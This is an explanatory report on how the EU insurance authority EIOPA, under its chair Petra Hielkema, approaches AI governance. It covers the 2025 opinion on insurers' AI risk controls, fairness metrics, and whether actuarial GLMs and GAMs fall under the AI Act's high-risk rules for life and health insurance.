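# EIOPA under Petra Hielkema: how the EU insurance authority approaches AI governance

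## EIOPA, its chair and the insurance law that already covered AI

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), based in Frankfurt, is the European Union body that coordinates the supervision of insurers and workplace pension funds. Petra Hielkema, a Dutch former central banker, has chaired it since September 2021. In August 2025 EIOPA published an opinion on how insurers should govern the AI they use, and in 2026 it campaigned to keep traditional pricing models out of the strictest part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Both positions rest on the claim that other, mostly older laws on how insurers manage risk, treat customers and run their computer systems already apply to AI, whether or not the drafters had AI in mind. The practical effect of that claim depends on what EIOPA has the power to enforce and what those laws require.

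### What EIOPA is and what it can do

EU legislators created EIOPA after the financial crisis, in *Regulation (EU) No 1094/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) (the EIOPA Regulation). Until then, national supervisors had coordinated through committees. In recital 7, the legislators wrote that this was no longer enough because the Union had no mechanism to ensure that national supervisors reached the best possible decisions about firms working across borders. EIOPA has two sister authorities, one for banking and one for securities markets. All three belong to a wider system that includes the national supervisors and the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the financial system as a whole.

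National authorities still supervise individual insurers. The EIOPA Regulation gives them that duty, and Solvency II, the main EU directive on insurers' finances, makes the authority in an insurer's home state responsible for its financial supervision. That authority licenses the insurer, inspects its books and can intervene when something is wrong. EIOPA's task is to get 27 national authorities to apply the same law in much the same way, which EU texts call "supervisory convergence".

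The case of the insurer Euroins Romania illustrates the division of labour between EIOPA and national supervisors. As the Board of Appeal of the European Supervisory Authorities (2023) recounts, Bulgaria's supervisor, which was responsible for the wider Euroins group, told EIOPA in February 2023 that it was concerned about how Romania's supervisor was handling the firm. It proposed that outside auditors and actuaries review the firm's reserves and reinsurance. EIOPA wrote to both authorities that it would make its own assessment, but it did not take over supervision of the company.

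National supervisors also run EIOPA. The heads of the national authorities, one per member state, each have a vote on its main decision-making body, the Board of Supervisors. The chair sits with them, as do non-voting representatives of the European Commission, the ESRB and the two sister authorities. The Board must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a simple majority normally suffices, but technical standards and guidelines need a qualified majority, the EU formula that counts both states and population, according to *Article 44 Decision making* in the legal database Better Regulation. A smaller Management Board, made up of the chair and six national supervisors](EIOPA), oversees the running of the organisation.

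EIOPA's instruments differ considerably in legal force. The four below matter most for AI. The articles and uses listed come from EIOPA's overview.

| Instrument | Article of the EIOPA Regulation | When EIOPA uses it | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft technical standards | 10 to 15 | An EU law asks EIOPA to work out the detail | Binding once the Commission adopts them |
| Guidelines | 16 | Supervisors or firms should apply EU law uniformly | Not binding, but supervisors must comply or explain |
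| Opinions to national supervisors | 29(1)(a) | Supervisors interpret the same rules differently | Not binding |
| Supervisory statements | 29(2) | The rules are clear, but supervisory practice differs | Not binding |

Supervisors and firms must make every effort to follow a guideline. For the "comply or explain" procedure in Article 16, EIOPA's *Compliance and Reporting Rules* (2015) give each national supervisor two months after the translations are published to tell EIOPA whether it complies or intends to comply, and to give its reasons if not. Opinions and supervisory statements come under Article 29, so a national supervisor that disregards one does not have to give EIOPA a formal explanation.

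The 2025 text on AI is an opinion under Article 29(1)(a), addressed to national supervisors. It affects an insurer only if that insurer's supervisor acts on it, and the supervisor's authority to do so comes from the underlying laws.

EIOPA does have stronger powers. It can temporarily restrict or prohibit a financial product that threatens to seriously harm customers, issue binding decisions to settle some cross-border disputes between supervisors, and open a case against a national supervisor that misapplies EU law. These powers are meant for particular products and disputes, so they are poorly suited to setting out how a whole industry should govern its software.

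### Petra Hielkema

Hielkema studied law and economics as well as Russian studies, and began her career in Central Asia. According to dfv Euro Finance's *Petra Hielkema*, she worked at a law firm and then at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers in Almaty, Kazakhstan, between 1996 and 1999, and later in Kyrgyzstan, working on foreign investment.

In 2007 she joined De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, which also supervises insurers. According to her official biography, EIOPA's *Petra Hielkema*, she started as a policy adviser, helped develop Solvency II, and then became head of insurance policy. Solvency II is one of the laws that EIOPA now applies to AI. From 2015 she led the bank's centre for "fit and proper" assessments, which vet prospective board members of financial firms. In 2017 she moved to payments and market infrastructure, a job that also covered cyber intelligence,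 according to IPE's *Petra Hielkema*. That job gave her experience of IT risk from the operating side. She returned to insurance in 2020 as director of insurance supervision.

She had also been an alternate member of EIOPA's Board of Supervisors and had chaired its policy steering committee since March 2020. Atlas Magazine's *Petra Hielkema, new Chairperson of EIOPA* (2021) names Gabriel Bernardino as her predecessor.

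As chair, Hielkema represents EIOPA in law and can call a vote of the Board at any time, but she cannot set its policy alone and has no vote on technical standards or guidelines. She can argue for a position on AI in public, but EIOPA's formal decisions depend on the votes of national supervisors. *Article 49 Independence of the Chairperson* (2020) bars her from seeking or taking instructions from EU institutions, governments or anyone else, and bars them from trying to influence her. She answers mainly to the European Parliament, which can call her to a hearing at least once a year and demand a written report beforehand.

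The Board of Supervisors evaluated Hielkema's first term, found her performance satisfactory and proposed a second. The member states' governments agreed in the Council of the EU on 30 March 2026. *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/834* (2026) extended her term by five years from 1 September 2026. The law allows only one extension, so she must leave by the end of August 2031. In EIOPA's announcement (2026), Hielkema spoke of a "stable, future-proof and consumer-centric financial sector" and did not mention AI.

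Her other main platform is the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), the global standard-setter for insurance supervision, with members from more than 200 jurisdictions. Hielkema is a vice chair of its 40-member Executive Committee, which sets the association's strategy. Toshiyuki Miyoshi of Japan's Financial Services Agency chairs the committee, and his term runs to November 2027 (IAIS, 2025). EIOPA's *The IAIS elects Petra Hielkema as Vice Chair of the Executive Committee* (2024), published on 5 December 2024, gives her term as two years, so it would end around the start of December 2026. The IAIS still listed her as vice chair in the programme for its annual conference in Hong Kong on 12 and 13 November 2026. By early December, neither a renewal nor a successor had been publicly announced.

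At that conference she moderated the panel on AI. She also told delegates that cyber risk was growing more complex, especially with the use of frontier AI models, and that supervisors were assessing what this meant for insurers, according to a Xinhua report on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026). She leads the IAIS's FinTech Forum; IAIS's *Petra Hielkema* calls her its chair, while EIOPA calls her its "champion". Within the EU, she sits on the joint committee of the three sister authorities, on the ESRB's steering committee and general board, and on the forum that helps oversee the financial sector's most important technology suppliers, according to her official biography. She chaired the joint committee in 2022 but no longer does.

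### What the existing laws require

EIOPA's *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) bases the opinion on three laws and on more detailed rules under two of them. It acknowledges that when legislators approved these laws and rules, AI systems "did not exist or they were not widely used". That is fair for the two older laws, from 2009 and 2016, but harder to accept for the third, from December 2022, because EIOPA had by then been studying insurers' use of AI for several years.

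**Solvency II** is the directive on insurers' capital, governance and risk management. An insurer must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in two hundred. It must also have clear lines of responsibility and internal controls, and the data it uses to calculate its reserves (the money it sets aside for future claims) must be accurate, complete and appropriate. If a motor insurer uses a machine-learning model to predict the final cost of its open injury claims, and the training data leave out the slow, expensive cases, the model will underestimate the cost and the insurer will set aside too little. Solvency II doesn't mention machine learning, but the insurer must still check the data, and its board is still responsible for the result.

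The **Insurance Distribution Directive (IDD)** governs how firms design and sell insurance. Anyone who sells a policy must act honestly, fairly and professionally in the customer's best interests, and must find out what the customer wants and needs before the sale. The company that designs a product must define who it is for, test it and keep reviewing it. The same duties apply when a firm sells home insurance through a chatbot instead of a human agent. If the chatbot steers tenants towards a policy that covers the building, which they do not own, the firm is at fault even though software made the recommendation.

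The **Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)** deals with IT risk in financial firms. Insurers must know which systems they depend on, protect them, and have tested plans for recovering from a failure or an attack. They must also manage the risks of using outside technology suppliers. For example, an insurer that buys a system to check photographs of damaged cars and approve small claims must have a plan for paying those claims some other way if the supplier goes offline. EIOPA is also concerned that one failure could affect many insurers at once, because a few companies provide the underlying AI technology.

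DORA does the least to regulate the quality of an AI system's output. A pricing model can run without interruption, on well-protected servers, and still produce unfair prices for some customers. To address that unfairness, supervisors have to use the IDD and Solvency II's governance rules, which are much more general. A duty to act in customers' best interests does not specify how far an insurer must be able to explain a model's output, or how to test it for bias. Two supervisors could read the same article and ask for different things. Opinions under Article 29(1)(a) are meant to fix this sort of problem.

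The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds to the existing insurance laws. Most accounts divide it into four levels of risk. The Act bans some practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. High-risk systems carry the heaviest duties; in insurance, these are systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health cover. A third group carries transparency duties, so customers must be told when they are chatting with a machine. Everything else counts as minimal risk and faces few new obligations, though firms can sign up to voluntary codes of conduct. Motor pricing falls outside the high-risk category, and insurance laws provide most of the rules for it.

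### EIOPA's work on AI before 2024

EIOPA's work on AI grew out of its work on "big data", the late-2010s term for large datasets and the tools used to analyse them. In 2018 it published a joint report with its two sister authorities on how financial firms used such data. A review of motor and health insurance followed in 2019. According to the law firm CMS's *EIOPA: Big data analytics in motor and health insurance*, the review found that 31% of firms already used AI or machine learning and a third used cloud computing, with about another third planning to move to it within three years. EIOPA announced further work on data security and consumer protection, both of which were covered by laws it already oversaw.

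EIOPA next convened a group of outside experts on digital ethics in insurance, which published six AI governance principles in June 2021: proportionality, fairness and non-discrimination, transparency and explainability, human oversight, data governance and record-keeping, and robustness and performance. The report set out the group's views and did not bind anyone, including EIOPA. But the later opinion takes much of its vocabulary from the report, and EIOPA lists it among the work the opinion draws on.

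In 2023 EIOPA addressed differential pricing, which here means charging different prices to customers who present the same risk and cost the same to serve. Suppose two drivers have the same car, address and claims record. One compares offers every year and pays €400. The other has renewed for a decade without comparing offers and pays €520, because the insurer's model predicts that she will not leave. The extra €120 is unrelated to her chance of an accident. Insurers could do this long before machine learning, but better prediction makes it easier to identify customers who will accept the higher price. EIOPA says that exploiting a customer's "willingness to pay" or reluctance to shop around when setting prices can raise significant concerns about consumer protection.

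EIOPA addressed the practice in a supervisory statement, which it uses when the rules are clear but supervisors enforce them differently. It could not say the rules were as clear for AI in general, and in 2025 it issued an opinion instead.

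## How the August 2025 opinion tells supervisors to judge an insurer's AI

EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) centres on a two-step procedure. An insurer first assesses how much each of its AI systems could harm its customers or the company itself, then chooses controls to match. The Opinion is addressed to national supervisors under Article 29(1)(a), and the same procedure applies to intermediaries such as brokers.

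### Scope and purpose

The opinion covers AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk. It applies to motor pricing, most claims handling and customer chatbots, but not to the models that price life and health cover for individuals. EIOPA acknowledges that Solvency II and the IDD apply to those models too, but it excluded them to avoid overlap with the AI Act. As a result, the opinion does not explain what the IDD's duty of fairness means for a health insurer's pricing model. EIOPA takes its definition of an AI system from the AI Act, but adds that insurance law requires proportionate controls on any mathematical model, AI or not.

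EIOPA also says the opinion adds no new requirements. Insurers doubted this when EIOPA consulted on a draft between February and May 2025. Insurance Europe's *Response to EIOPA consultation paper on its Opinion on AI governance* (2025), sent on behalf of 39 national insurance associations, objected to the constant use of "should", which supervisors might read as an obligation. The federation wanted EIOPA to delete anything existing laws did not explicitly cover, or at least label it as a suggestion. Others worried about the effect on small firms and low-risk systems, according to DLA Piper's *AI and insurance* (2025).

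The August opinion kept "should" throughout. EIOPA's *Consultation Paper on Opinion on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Risk Management* (2025), the February draft, had used "shall" for one of EIOPA's own expectations, and EIOPA changed it to "should". EIOPA also gave the "no new requirements" statement its own paragraph and added that the opinion does not change the scope of existing insurance law, which makes the claim clearer but doesn't prove it.

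In its impact assessment, EIOPA compared the opinion with doing nothing and with writing detailed rules for each use of AI. Half of the non-life insurers in its 2024 survey already used AI. EIOPA reasoned that if it did nothing, insurers might put off investing because they were unsure what supervisors expected, supervisors in different countries might make different demands, and firms would have to rebuild controls they had already paid for if guidance came later. Detailed rules would largely deal with the risks of the uses they covered, but EIOPA would have to write them one at a time, leaving some uses without rules in the meantime, and compliance could be expensive.

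EIOPA acknowledged that the general guidance it chose may not be detailed enough for some uses, and that poorly governed systems could reach the market as a result. It did not quantify the costs or benefits of any option, and it left open the possibility of more detailed guidance later.

### Step one: how much could the system affect?

For customers, EIOPA lists these criteria:

- how much data the system processes, and how sensitive the data are
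- how many customers it affects, including vulnerable ones
- how far it can act on its own
- whether it deals with customers or only supports internal work that has no direct effect on them
- what harm it could do to an individual, for example through discrimination
- whether it needs personal data such as age to assess risk
- whether the insurance is compulsory or important for financial inclusion

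For the insurer, the criteria are whether a critical activity depends on the system and how a failure would affect the firm's finances, legal obligations and reputation. A system that is likely to have little impact needs only a simple assessment.

The criteria on the number of customers and on internal use were not in the draft. Insurance Europe had asked for a distinction between customer-facing and internal systems. The Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE), in *EIOPA Consultation*, pointed out that Solvency II ties proportionality to the nature, scale and complexity of the insurer's business, but a small insurer can run a claims system that seriously harms people. This raised the question of whether the insurer's controls should reflect its size or the harm. EIOPA's final text ties the assessment to the system's potential impact on customers and on the insurer, so small size alone does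 not justify light controls.

Insurance Europe also argued that nearly any system involving customers could affect their right to non-discrimination, so this criterion would make all such systems high-risk. EIOPA kept the criterion. The objection is weaker because insurers have to weigh all the criteria together, so this one doesn't decide the result alone.

The opinion does not mention energy use. Commain raised this omission in *BETTER FINANCE responds to EIOPA’s Public Consultation*, written for a European federation of investors and users of financial services. He argued that AI can considerably raise a firm's electricity consumption, and that the resulting risk to its reputation falls under Article 46 of Solvency II. EIOPA did not add environmental impact to the final text. An insurer could still count it as a reputational risk, but the opinion does not specifically prompt supervisors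 to ask about it.

The AAE wanted more examples from non-life insurance, such as automated claims handling and property pricing. EIOPA added a list of uses (pricing, underwriting, claims and fraud detection) and a footnote on motor insurance, but did not apply the two steps to any of these uses.

Suppose a motor insurer has two systems. One searches internal claims manuals and shows staff the relevant passages. The other is a machine-learning model that sets prices for the liability cover that drivers must buy by law. A short assessment should be enough for the search tool, because it uses no customer data, makes no decisions, and can be replaced by opening the manual if it fails. The pricing model needs a full assessment because it processes personal data on every applicant, sets premiums automatically and affects people who cannot simply go without the product. The insurer also loses money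 if the model underprices thousands of policies.

Even the search tool deserves some thought. Commain warned that seemingly trivial internal uses can disrupt services to customers. For example, a tool that keeps returning last year's manual could lead staff to refuse valid claims.

### Step two: six areas of control

EIOPA sorts the possible controls into six areas and cites existing law for each. In the table, "Solvency II rules" means Commission Delegated Regulation 2015/35 and "IDD product rules" means Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/2358. Both regulations add detail to the corresponding directives.

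| Area | Legal basis | What EIOPA expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness and ethics | IDD, Art. 17 | Staff guidance, efforts to remove bias, monitoring of outcomes, a way to complain |
| Data governance | Solvency II, Art. 82; Solvency II rules, Art. 260; IDD product rules, Art. 6 | Complete, accurate and appropriate data, with limitations documented |
| Record keeping | Solvency II rules, Art. 258; IDD product rules, Art. 9 | Records of data and methods that allow others to trace and reproduce the model |
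| Explainability | IDD, Art. 20; Solvency II rules, Art. 258; IDD product rules, Art. 8 | Meaningful explanations suited to the audience |
| Human oversight | Solvency II, Art. 46; Solvency II rules, Art. 258; IDD product rules, Art. 7 | Defined responsibilities, from the board down, and trained staff |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Solvency II, Art. 46; Solvency II rules, Art. 258; DORA, Arts. 6 to 12 | Performance measures, protection against attack, fallback plans |

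On fairness, the draft called for training data "free of bias". Insurance Europe and the AAE both thought this unrealistic, partly because some biases only show up once a model is running. EIOPA now expects insurers to make "reasonable efforts" to remove bias, including unlawful proxies, which are permitted characteristics that stand in for forbidden ones. A footnote gives a motor insurance example from the European Commission. An insurer may charge more for a larger engine, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars, because engine size matters to the risk, but it may not use the driver's height or weight, which would mostly serve to identify men.

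EIOPA applies Solvency II's data standard to the data behind any AI system in scope. That standard, in Article 82, applies to reserves, and the more detailed rules also cover data for underwriting. A fraud detector neither calculates reserves nor underwrites, so EIOPA's expectation for its data has to rest on Solvency II's much vaguer duty of sound governance. This gives some force to Insurance Europe's doubts about new duties. Insurance Europe asked EIOPA to confirm that the data section applied only within the scope of the articles it cited, but EIOPA did not write that limit into the final text.

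**Records and bought-in systems.** Commain thought the expectations on records added no new duty and called them "merely the logical extension of existing legislation to new processes". Insurance Europe objected that an insurer that buys a system often cannot see its training data or code. EIOPA responded by adding a paragraph under which the insurer remains responsible for any system it uses and should obtain information from the supplier about the system's abilities, training data and limits. If the supplier withholds details as intellectual property, the insurer should compensate with contract clauses, outside audits or its own testing. Commain had also insisted that insurers stay liable to customers for bought-in systems.

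**Explainability.** An insurer can choose a model that is easy to explain, or use a complex model only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional one. It can also use tools that estimate how each input affected a result. EIOPA moved the names of two such tools, LIME and SHAP, to a footnote after the AAE warned that naming them might look like an endorsement. Supervisors and auditors should get a full account of how the system works. Customers who ask should get a plain explanation of how the system influenced a decision that materially affects them.

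Some systems that process images or text cannot be fully explained. For these, EIOPA lets insurers compensate with other controls, such as closer human oversight or stricter data governance. The draft put few limits on this option, but after the consultation EIOPA restricted it to uses with no suitable alternative.

**Human oversight.** The board is responsible for the firm's use of AI and must know enough about it to understand the risks. Compliance and audit staff check that the use is legal, and actuaries control the systems within their field. Insurance Europe wanted EIOPA to accept oversight of the system as a whole, without a person involved in every decision, while the AAE favoured a "human-in-the-loop" principle. EIOPA adopted neither position, which leaves supervisors to decide how often a person must step in. It did accept Commain's point that smaller firms, which may lack the staff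 for every oversight role, can outsource some of the work but remain responsible for it.

**Accuracy and security.** Insurers should watch for "model drift", a decline in performance as real-world conditions diverge from the training data. EIOPA added this after the AAE asked for it. Insurers should also protect their systems against attacks such as data poisoning (planting false examples in the training data) and have a fallback in case they fail. On 31 July 2026, the three EU financial authorities issued a joint statement on IT risks from the most advanced AI models, according to Gazeta Ubezpieczeniowa's *Europejscy nadzorcy chcą wspólnego podejścia do ryzyk AI w sektorze finansowym* (2026). They encouraged supervisors and firms to use it as a basis for discussion.

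A named person in charge, a test on sample questions and a link to the original passage would probably be enough for the motor insurer's search tool. The price model needs controls in all six areas. The insurer would check the data for gaps and proxies, record each version, compare predictions with actual claims, and keep an older price list ready in case the model fails. It would also struggle to justify a model that nobody can explain, because insurers priced motor cover for decades with simpler formulas. Since that suitable alternative exists, extra human oversight alone should not satisfy the supervisor.

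### Why Annex I warns about fairness metrics

Annex I contains non-binding examples from EIOPA's 2021 expert group, including eleven kinds of record for higher-risk uses and five ways to measure fairness. The draft presented the fairness metrics with hardly any comment. Insurance Europe wanted them removed because they had no specific connection to insurance, and the AAE warned that using them uncritically could mislead. EIOPA kept them, but added that some could conflict with "actuarial fairness", the principle that customers with the same risk pay the same price.

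In a hypothetical example, a motor insurer offers a discount to everyone whose expected claims are below €250 a year. In group A, 80 of 100 applicants qualify, compared with 40 of 100 in group B. If the estimates are right, the discount is actuarially fair, because two people with the same expected claims pay the same price whichever group they belong to. But it doesn't meet "demographic parity", which requires both groups to receive the discount at the same rate.

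The insurer could reach parity by giving the discount to 40 more people in group B, although their expected claims are €250 or more. Applicants in group A with the same expected claims would still pay full price. It could instead withdraw the discount from 40 people in group A, who would then pay more than equally safe drivers in group B. Unless the insurer scraps the discount or gives it to everyone, reaching parity means charging some people different prices for the same risk.

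Other metrics in the annex give a different result. One of them, "equalised odds", measures whether the system identifies the right people equally well in each group. An insurer with perfect estimates passes, because everyone who should get the discount gets it and nobody else does.

If the training data exaggerate group B's claims, the insurer will overestimate the risk of some safe drivers in that group and deny them the discount. Charging equal prices for equal estimates will hide the mistake. The insurer could find it by comparing predicted and actual claims in each group, but only if it knows who belongs to which group. The AAE pointed out that insurers often lack data on protected characteristics such as race and asked for guidance on indirect tests, which the final text does not give.

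The AAE also asked which definition of fairness insurers should use, and EIOPA left the choice to insurers. The AAE (2025) later called EIOPA's approach "proportionate and realistic". No single metric suits both a pricing model and a chatbot, but leaving the choice open means two supervisors could accept different tests for the same pricing model.

### Does existing law suffice?

EIOPA's later work casts some doubt on whether existing law is enough. Announcing its third report on how the IDD is working, EIOPA (2026) wrote that the directive does not "comprehensively regulate digital channels" or give detailed guidance on AI-based advice. It saw room to clarify the rules. The report draws partly on two surveys of national supervisors, who apply the directive.

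*EIOPA's Third IDD Report* (Lehtmets, 2026) describes the gaps in more detail. Article 10 of the IDD requires people who sell insurance to have adequate knowledge and skills and a good reputation. Software cannot meet these requirements, which were written for people, so it is unclear who is responsible for its advice. Companies outside the EU can also offer AI tools without a licence to advise European customers. Supervisors struggle to investigate because a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next day, and sometimes a screenshot is the only evidence.

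In August 2025, two weeks after the opinion came out, someone asked EIOPA whether public AI chatbots could count as insurance distributors. The person had obtained detailed offers for specific products from widely used chatbots. One chatbot had also recommended a level of cover based on personal data. EIOPA forwarded the question to the European Commission, and EIOPA's page on the question shows no answer.

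These gaps weaken the opinion less than they might seem to, because a licensed insurer is still responsible for its chatbot under the IDD's general duties, even if Article 10 fits badly. But the supervisor may have nobody to hold responsible when a general-purpose chatbot recommends a policy and no licensed firm is involved. EIOPA cannot fix that by interpreting the directive, because it is unclear whether the directive applies at all.

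### National uptake and the 2027 review

As of early December 2026, no national supervisor is publicly known to have applied the opinion to an insurer. This is only weak evidence that supervisors are ignoring it, because they do much of their work in private and need not report back on an opinion. Some also had similar guidance already, such as the 2021 principles on algorithms in decision-making from Germany's supervisor, BaFin, which the AAE cites. In a survey by EIOPA (2026), 49% of the insurers surveyed had a dedicated AI policy, up from a quarter in 2023, but the AI Act could explain the increase as easily as the opinion.

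EIOPA plans to examine how far national supervisors' practices have converged two years after publication, from August 2027. It does not say in the opinion how it will measure this. It would learn more by giving several supervisors the same motor pricing model and comparing what they ask the insurer to change. Comparing written policies would be easier but less informative, because nearly every supervisor can endorse six broad areas of control.

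## Where the AI Act's high-risk rules begin for life and health insurance

EIOPA's opinion covers only AI systems that fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, so a life or health insurer needs to know which of its models those rules cover. For each model, it has to ask, in order, whether the model is an AI system, whether its purpose is to assess risk or set prices for individuals in life or health insurance, and, if so, whether an exception for minor tasks applies. EIOPA spent much of 2026 arguing that two long-established statistical methods should stay out of the high-risk category, and much of the difficulty is in deciding whether they count as AI.

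### What counts as an AI system

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12 explains that the capability to infer "transcends basic data processing" by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that software outside this definition cannot be high-risk, however much it affects people.

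Any program that calculates premiums is machine-based and produces predictions, so disputes over whether it is an AI system will be about autonomy and inference. The Act's definition says only that a system "may" adapt, so a model whose weights never change after launch can still be an AI system.

The methods in dispute are generalised linear models (GLMs) and generalised additive models (GAMs). A GLM has this form:

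g(E[Y]) = β₀ + Σ βⱼxⱼ

Y is what the insurer wants to predict, such as a customer's claims over a year, and E[Y] is its expected value. Each xⱼ is a characteristic of the customer, each βⱼ is the fixed weight on that characteristic, and β₀ is the starting level. The link function g connects the weighted sum to the prediction. Insurers often use a logarithm for g, so the effects of the characteristics multiply rather than add.

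A life insurer might start from a base premium of €200 and multiply it by 1.5 for smokers and by 1.2 for an older age band. A smoker in that band would pay 200 × 1.5 × 1.2 = €360. In the formula, the starting level and the two weights are the natural logarithms of 200, 1.5 and 1.2, or about 5.30, 0.41 and 0.18. Anyone who has these three values can check the price with a calculator.

If the insurer enters age in years instead of bands, a GLM with a log link raises the price by the same percentage for every extra year, unless the actuary adds further terms. A GAM replaces βⱼxⱼ with a smooth curve, fⱼ(xⱼ), so the price can stay nearly flat from 25 to 40 and climb steeply after 60. An actuary can still plot each curve to see how it affects the price. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) describes GAMs as flexible models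 that remain interpretable.

### The doubt in paragraph 42

The Commission tried to separate AI from ordinary statistics in its guidelines on the definition of AI, first published in February 2025. Paragraph 42 excludes certain established methods, such as linear and logistic regression, both special cases of the generalised linear model (GLM). According to Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance pricing, EIOPA addresses the definition in paragraph 2.10 of its opinion and cites the same guidelines in footnote 11.

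Paragraph 42 is a weak basis for a general exemption. It concerns systems that improve, speed up or approximate mathematical optimisation, whereas a life-pricing model predicts deaths. It does not mention GAMs or GLMs as a class. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission's reasoning is weak too. It accepts that these methods infer, but says they do not go beyond basic data processing, and suggests that many years of established use could be a sign of this. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, objects in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that this contradicts Recital 12 and that a system's length of use should be irrelevant. That seems right. Boosted decision trees date from around 2000, so if age were the test, they too would eventually fall outside the definition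 of AI.

Actuaries differ on how to read the guidelines. In April 2026 the AAE treated them as already placing GLMs outside the definition. The German Association of Actuaries' *DAV Calls for Legal Clarification* (2026) is more cautious and acknowledges a "grey area".

Three ways of building a life-pricing model show where the doubt matters:

| Model | What the software works out | AI system? |
| --- | --- | --- |
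| GLM specified by hand | The weights | Probably not, if paragraph 42 extends to GLMs |
| GLM with automated variable selection | The weights, and which characteristics to use | Doubtful |
| Boosted decision trees | Nearly the whole structure | Almost certainly |

In a GLM specified by hand, actuaries decide that age, smoking and occupation matter, and the software estimates how much. With automated selection, they might give the software 300 characteristics and let it keep the 20 that predict best. The final formula looks the same, but nobody chose the characteristics in it in advance. Burning Cost places this version closer to boosted trees, which combine hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It considers boosted trees almost certain to meet the definition.

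### Which uses are high-risk

An AI system becomes high-risk under point 5(c) of Annex III if its intended purpose is risk assessment and pricing for natural persons in life and health insurance. On 19 May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on how to apply this, and the European Commission (2026) reads the category broadly. A system that only assesses risk, or only sets prices, is enough. The draft's insurance examples and explanations come down to this:

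| High-risk | Not high-risk under point 5(c) |
| --- | --- |
| Reviewing life applications using health, family history, occupation and mortality tables | Designing life products without assessing individuals |
| Predicting a risk group's yearly medical costs to set its premium | Checking health claims and working out the payment |
| Pricing accident, sickness, long-term care or credit life cover, or personal pensions | Pricing motor or home cover, or insurance-based investment products |
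| A pricing system that also detects fraud | A separate fraud-detection system |
| A model for both individual pricing and capital requirements | A model for capital requirements only |

Some of these are open to challenge. The medical-cost example concerns a group, although point 5(c) refers to natural persons. PensionsEurope (2026), which represents pension funds, objected to the inclusion of personal pensions. The insurance pages do not mention GLMs or GAMs, and the life example refers to mortality tables, which actuaries have used for centuries. A mortality table doesn't make software an AI system, but an insurer could easily think the example means it does.

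Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. The draft's clearest examples come from recruitment, such as software that schedules interviews or checks a professional licence against a register. By analogy, a tool that checks whether a life insurance application is complete could qualify. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically process personal data to evaluate someone's health, finances or behaviour. An AI system that prices individual life insurance does this when it predicts an applicant's risk of death, so it will almost always be high-risk.

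### What the classification requires

The Act divides duties between the "provider", which develops a system or puts its name on it, and the "deployer", which uses it. An insurer that builds its own pricing model is both. The main duties below come from the original Act, which the law firm VdA publishes in an annotated edition.

As provider, the insurer must:

- manage the system's risks throughout its life and examine the data for bias
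- keep technical documentation and automatic logs, and write instructions for use
- design the system for human oversight, accuracy, robustness and security
- run a quality management system, carry out a conformity assessment and register the system in an EU database
- monitor the system in use and report serious incidents

An insurer that deploys a high-risk AI system must follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and tell applicants that a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

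The insurer must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Most private companies that use high-risk AI are exempt, but Article 27 includes life and health insurers. They must describe how they will use the system and how often, which groups it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They send the result to the authority that enforces the Act.

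Insurers that comply with Solvency II's governance rules thereby satisfy the AI Act's duty for deployers to monitor the system and most of its quality management duty. They can keep the AI documentation and logs with their other regulatory records. They must still meet the Act's own requirements for risk management, monitoring after launch and incident reporting, and they are not exempt from the fundamental rights assessment.

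Under Article 74(6), the national financial supervisor enforces the high-risk rules for insurers, although a member state can choose another authority. EIOPA has no enforcement role. If a technology company sells an underwriting assistant that runs on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office supervises the seller, while the national authority supervises the insurer that uses it. Breaches of most of the duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller firms.

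These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, moved the date for life and health insurance to 2 December 2027. Insurance Europe had welcomed the idea of a delay but doubted that lawmakers would act in time. The law firm Cooley reports that the Omnibus became law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 27 July, six days before the original start date.

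A system in service before December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, under the text in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026). An insurer could therefore launch a boosted-tree model in November 2027 and not have to meet these duties at first. Insurers re-estimate pricing models regularly, but the draft guidelines contain no insurance example of a change significant enough to end the exemption.

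The Omnibus also simplified the fundamental rights assessment. Insurers may refer to the data protection assessment they have already done, and the AI Office must supply a template.

### EIOPA's campaign in 2026

EIOPA tried to use the Omnibus to settle the status of GLMs and GAMs. Its Board of Supervisors agreed on a letter on 24 March, and Hielkema sent it to the Parliament, the Council and the Commission on 13 April, according to the AAE's *The AAE supports EIOPA's call to clarify the application* (2026). EIOPA published it the next day as *Letter to EU institutions on AI Act and EU Insurance legislation* (2026).

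In *EIOPA – proposte di modifica all'AI Act* (2026), the Italian law firm BonelliErede quotes the two amendments EIOPA proposed. One would have let EIOPA and its sister authorities "provide input" for guidelines on applying the Act to financial firms. The other would have added an exception to point 5(c) for human-supervised AI systems "relying solely on generalised linear models" (GLMs) or generalised additive models. BonelliErede adds that EIOPA wanted GLMs excluded from the definition of an AI system, or at least from the high-risk category.

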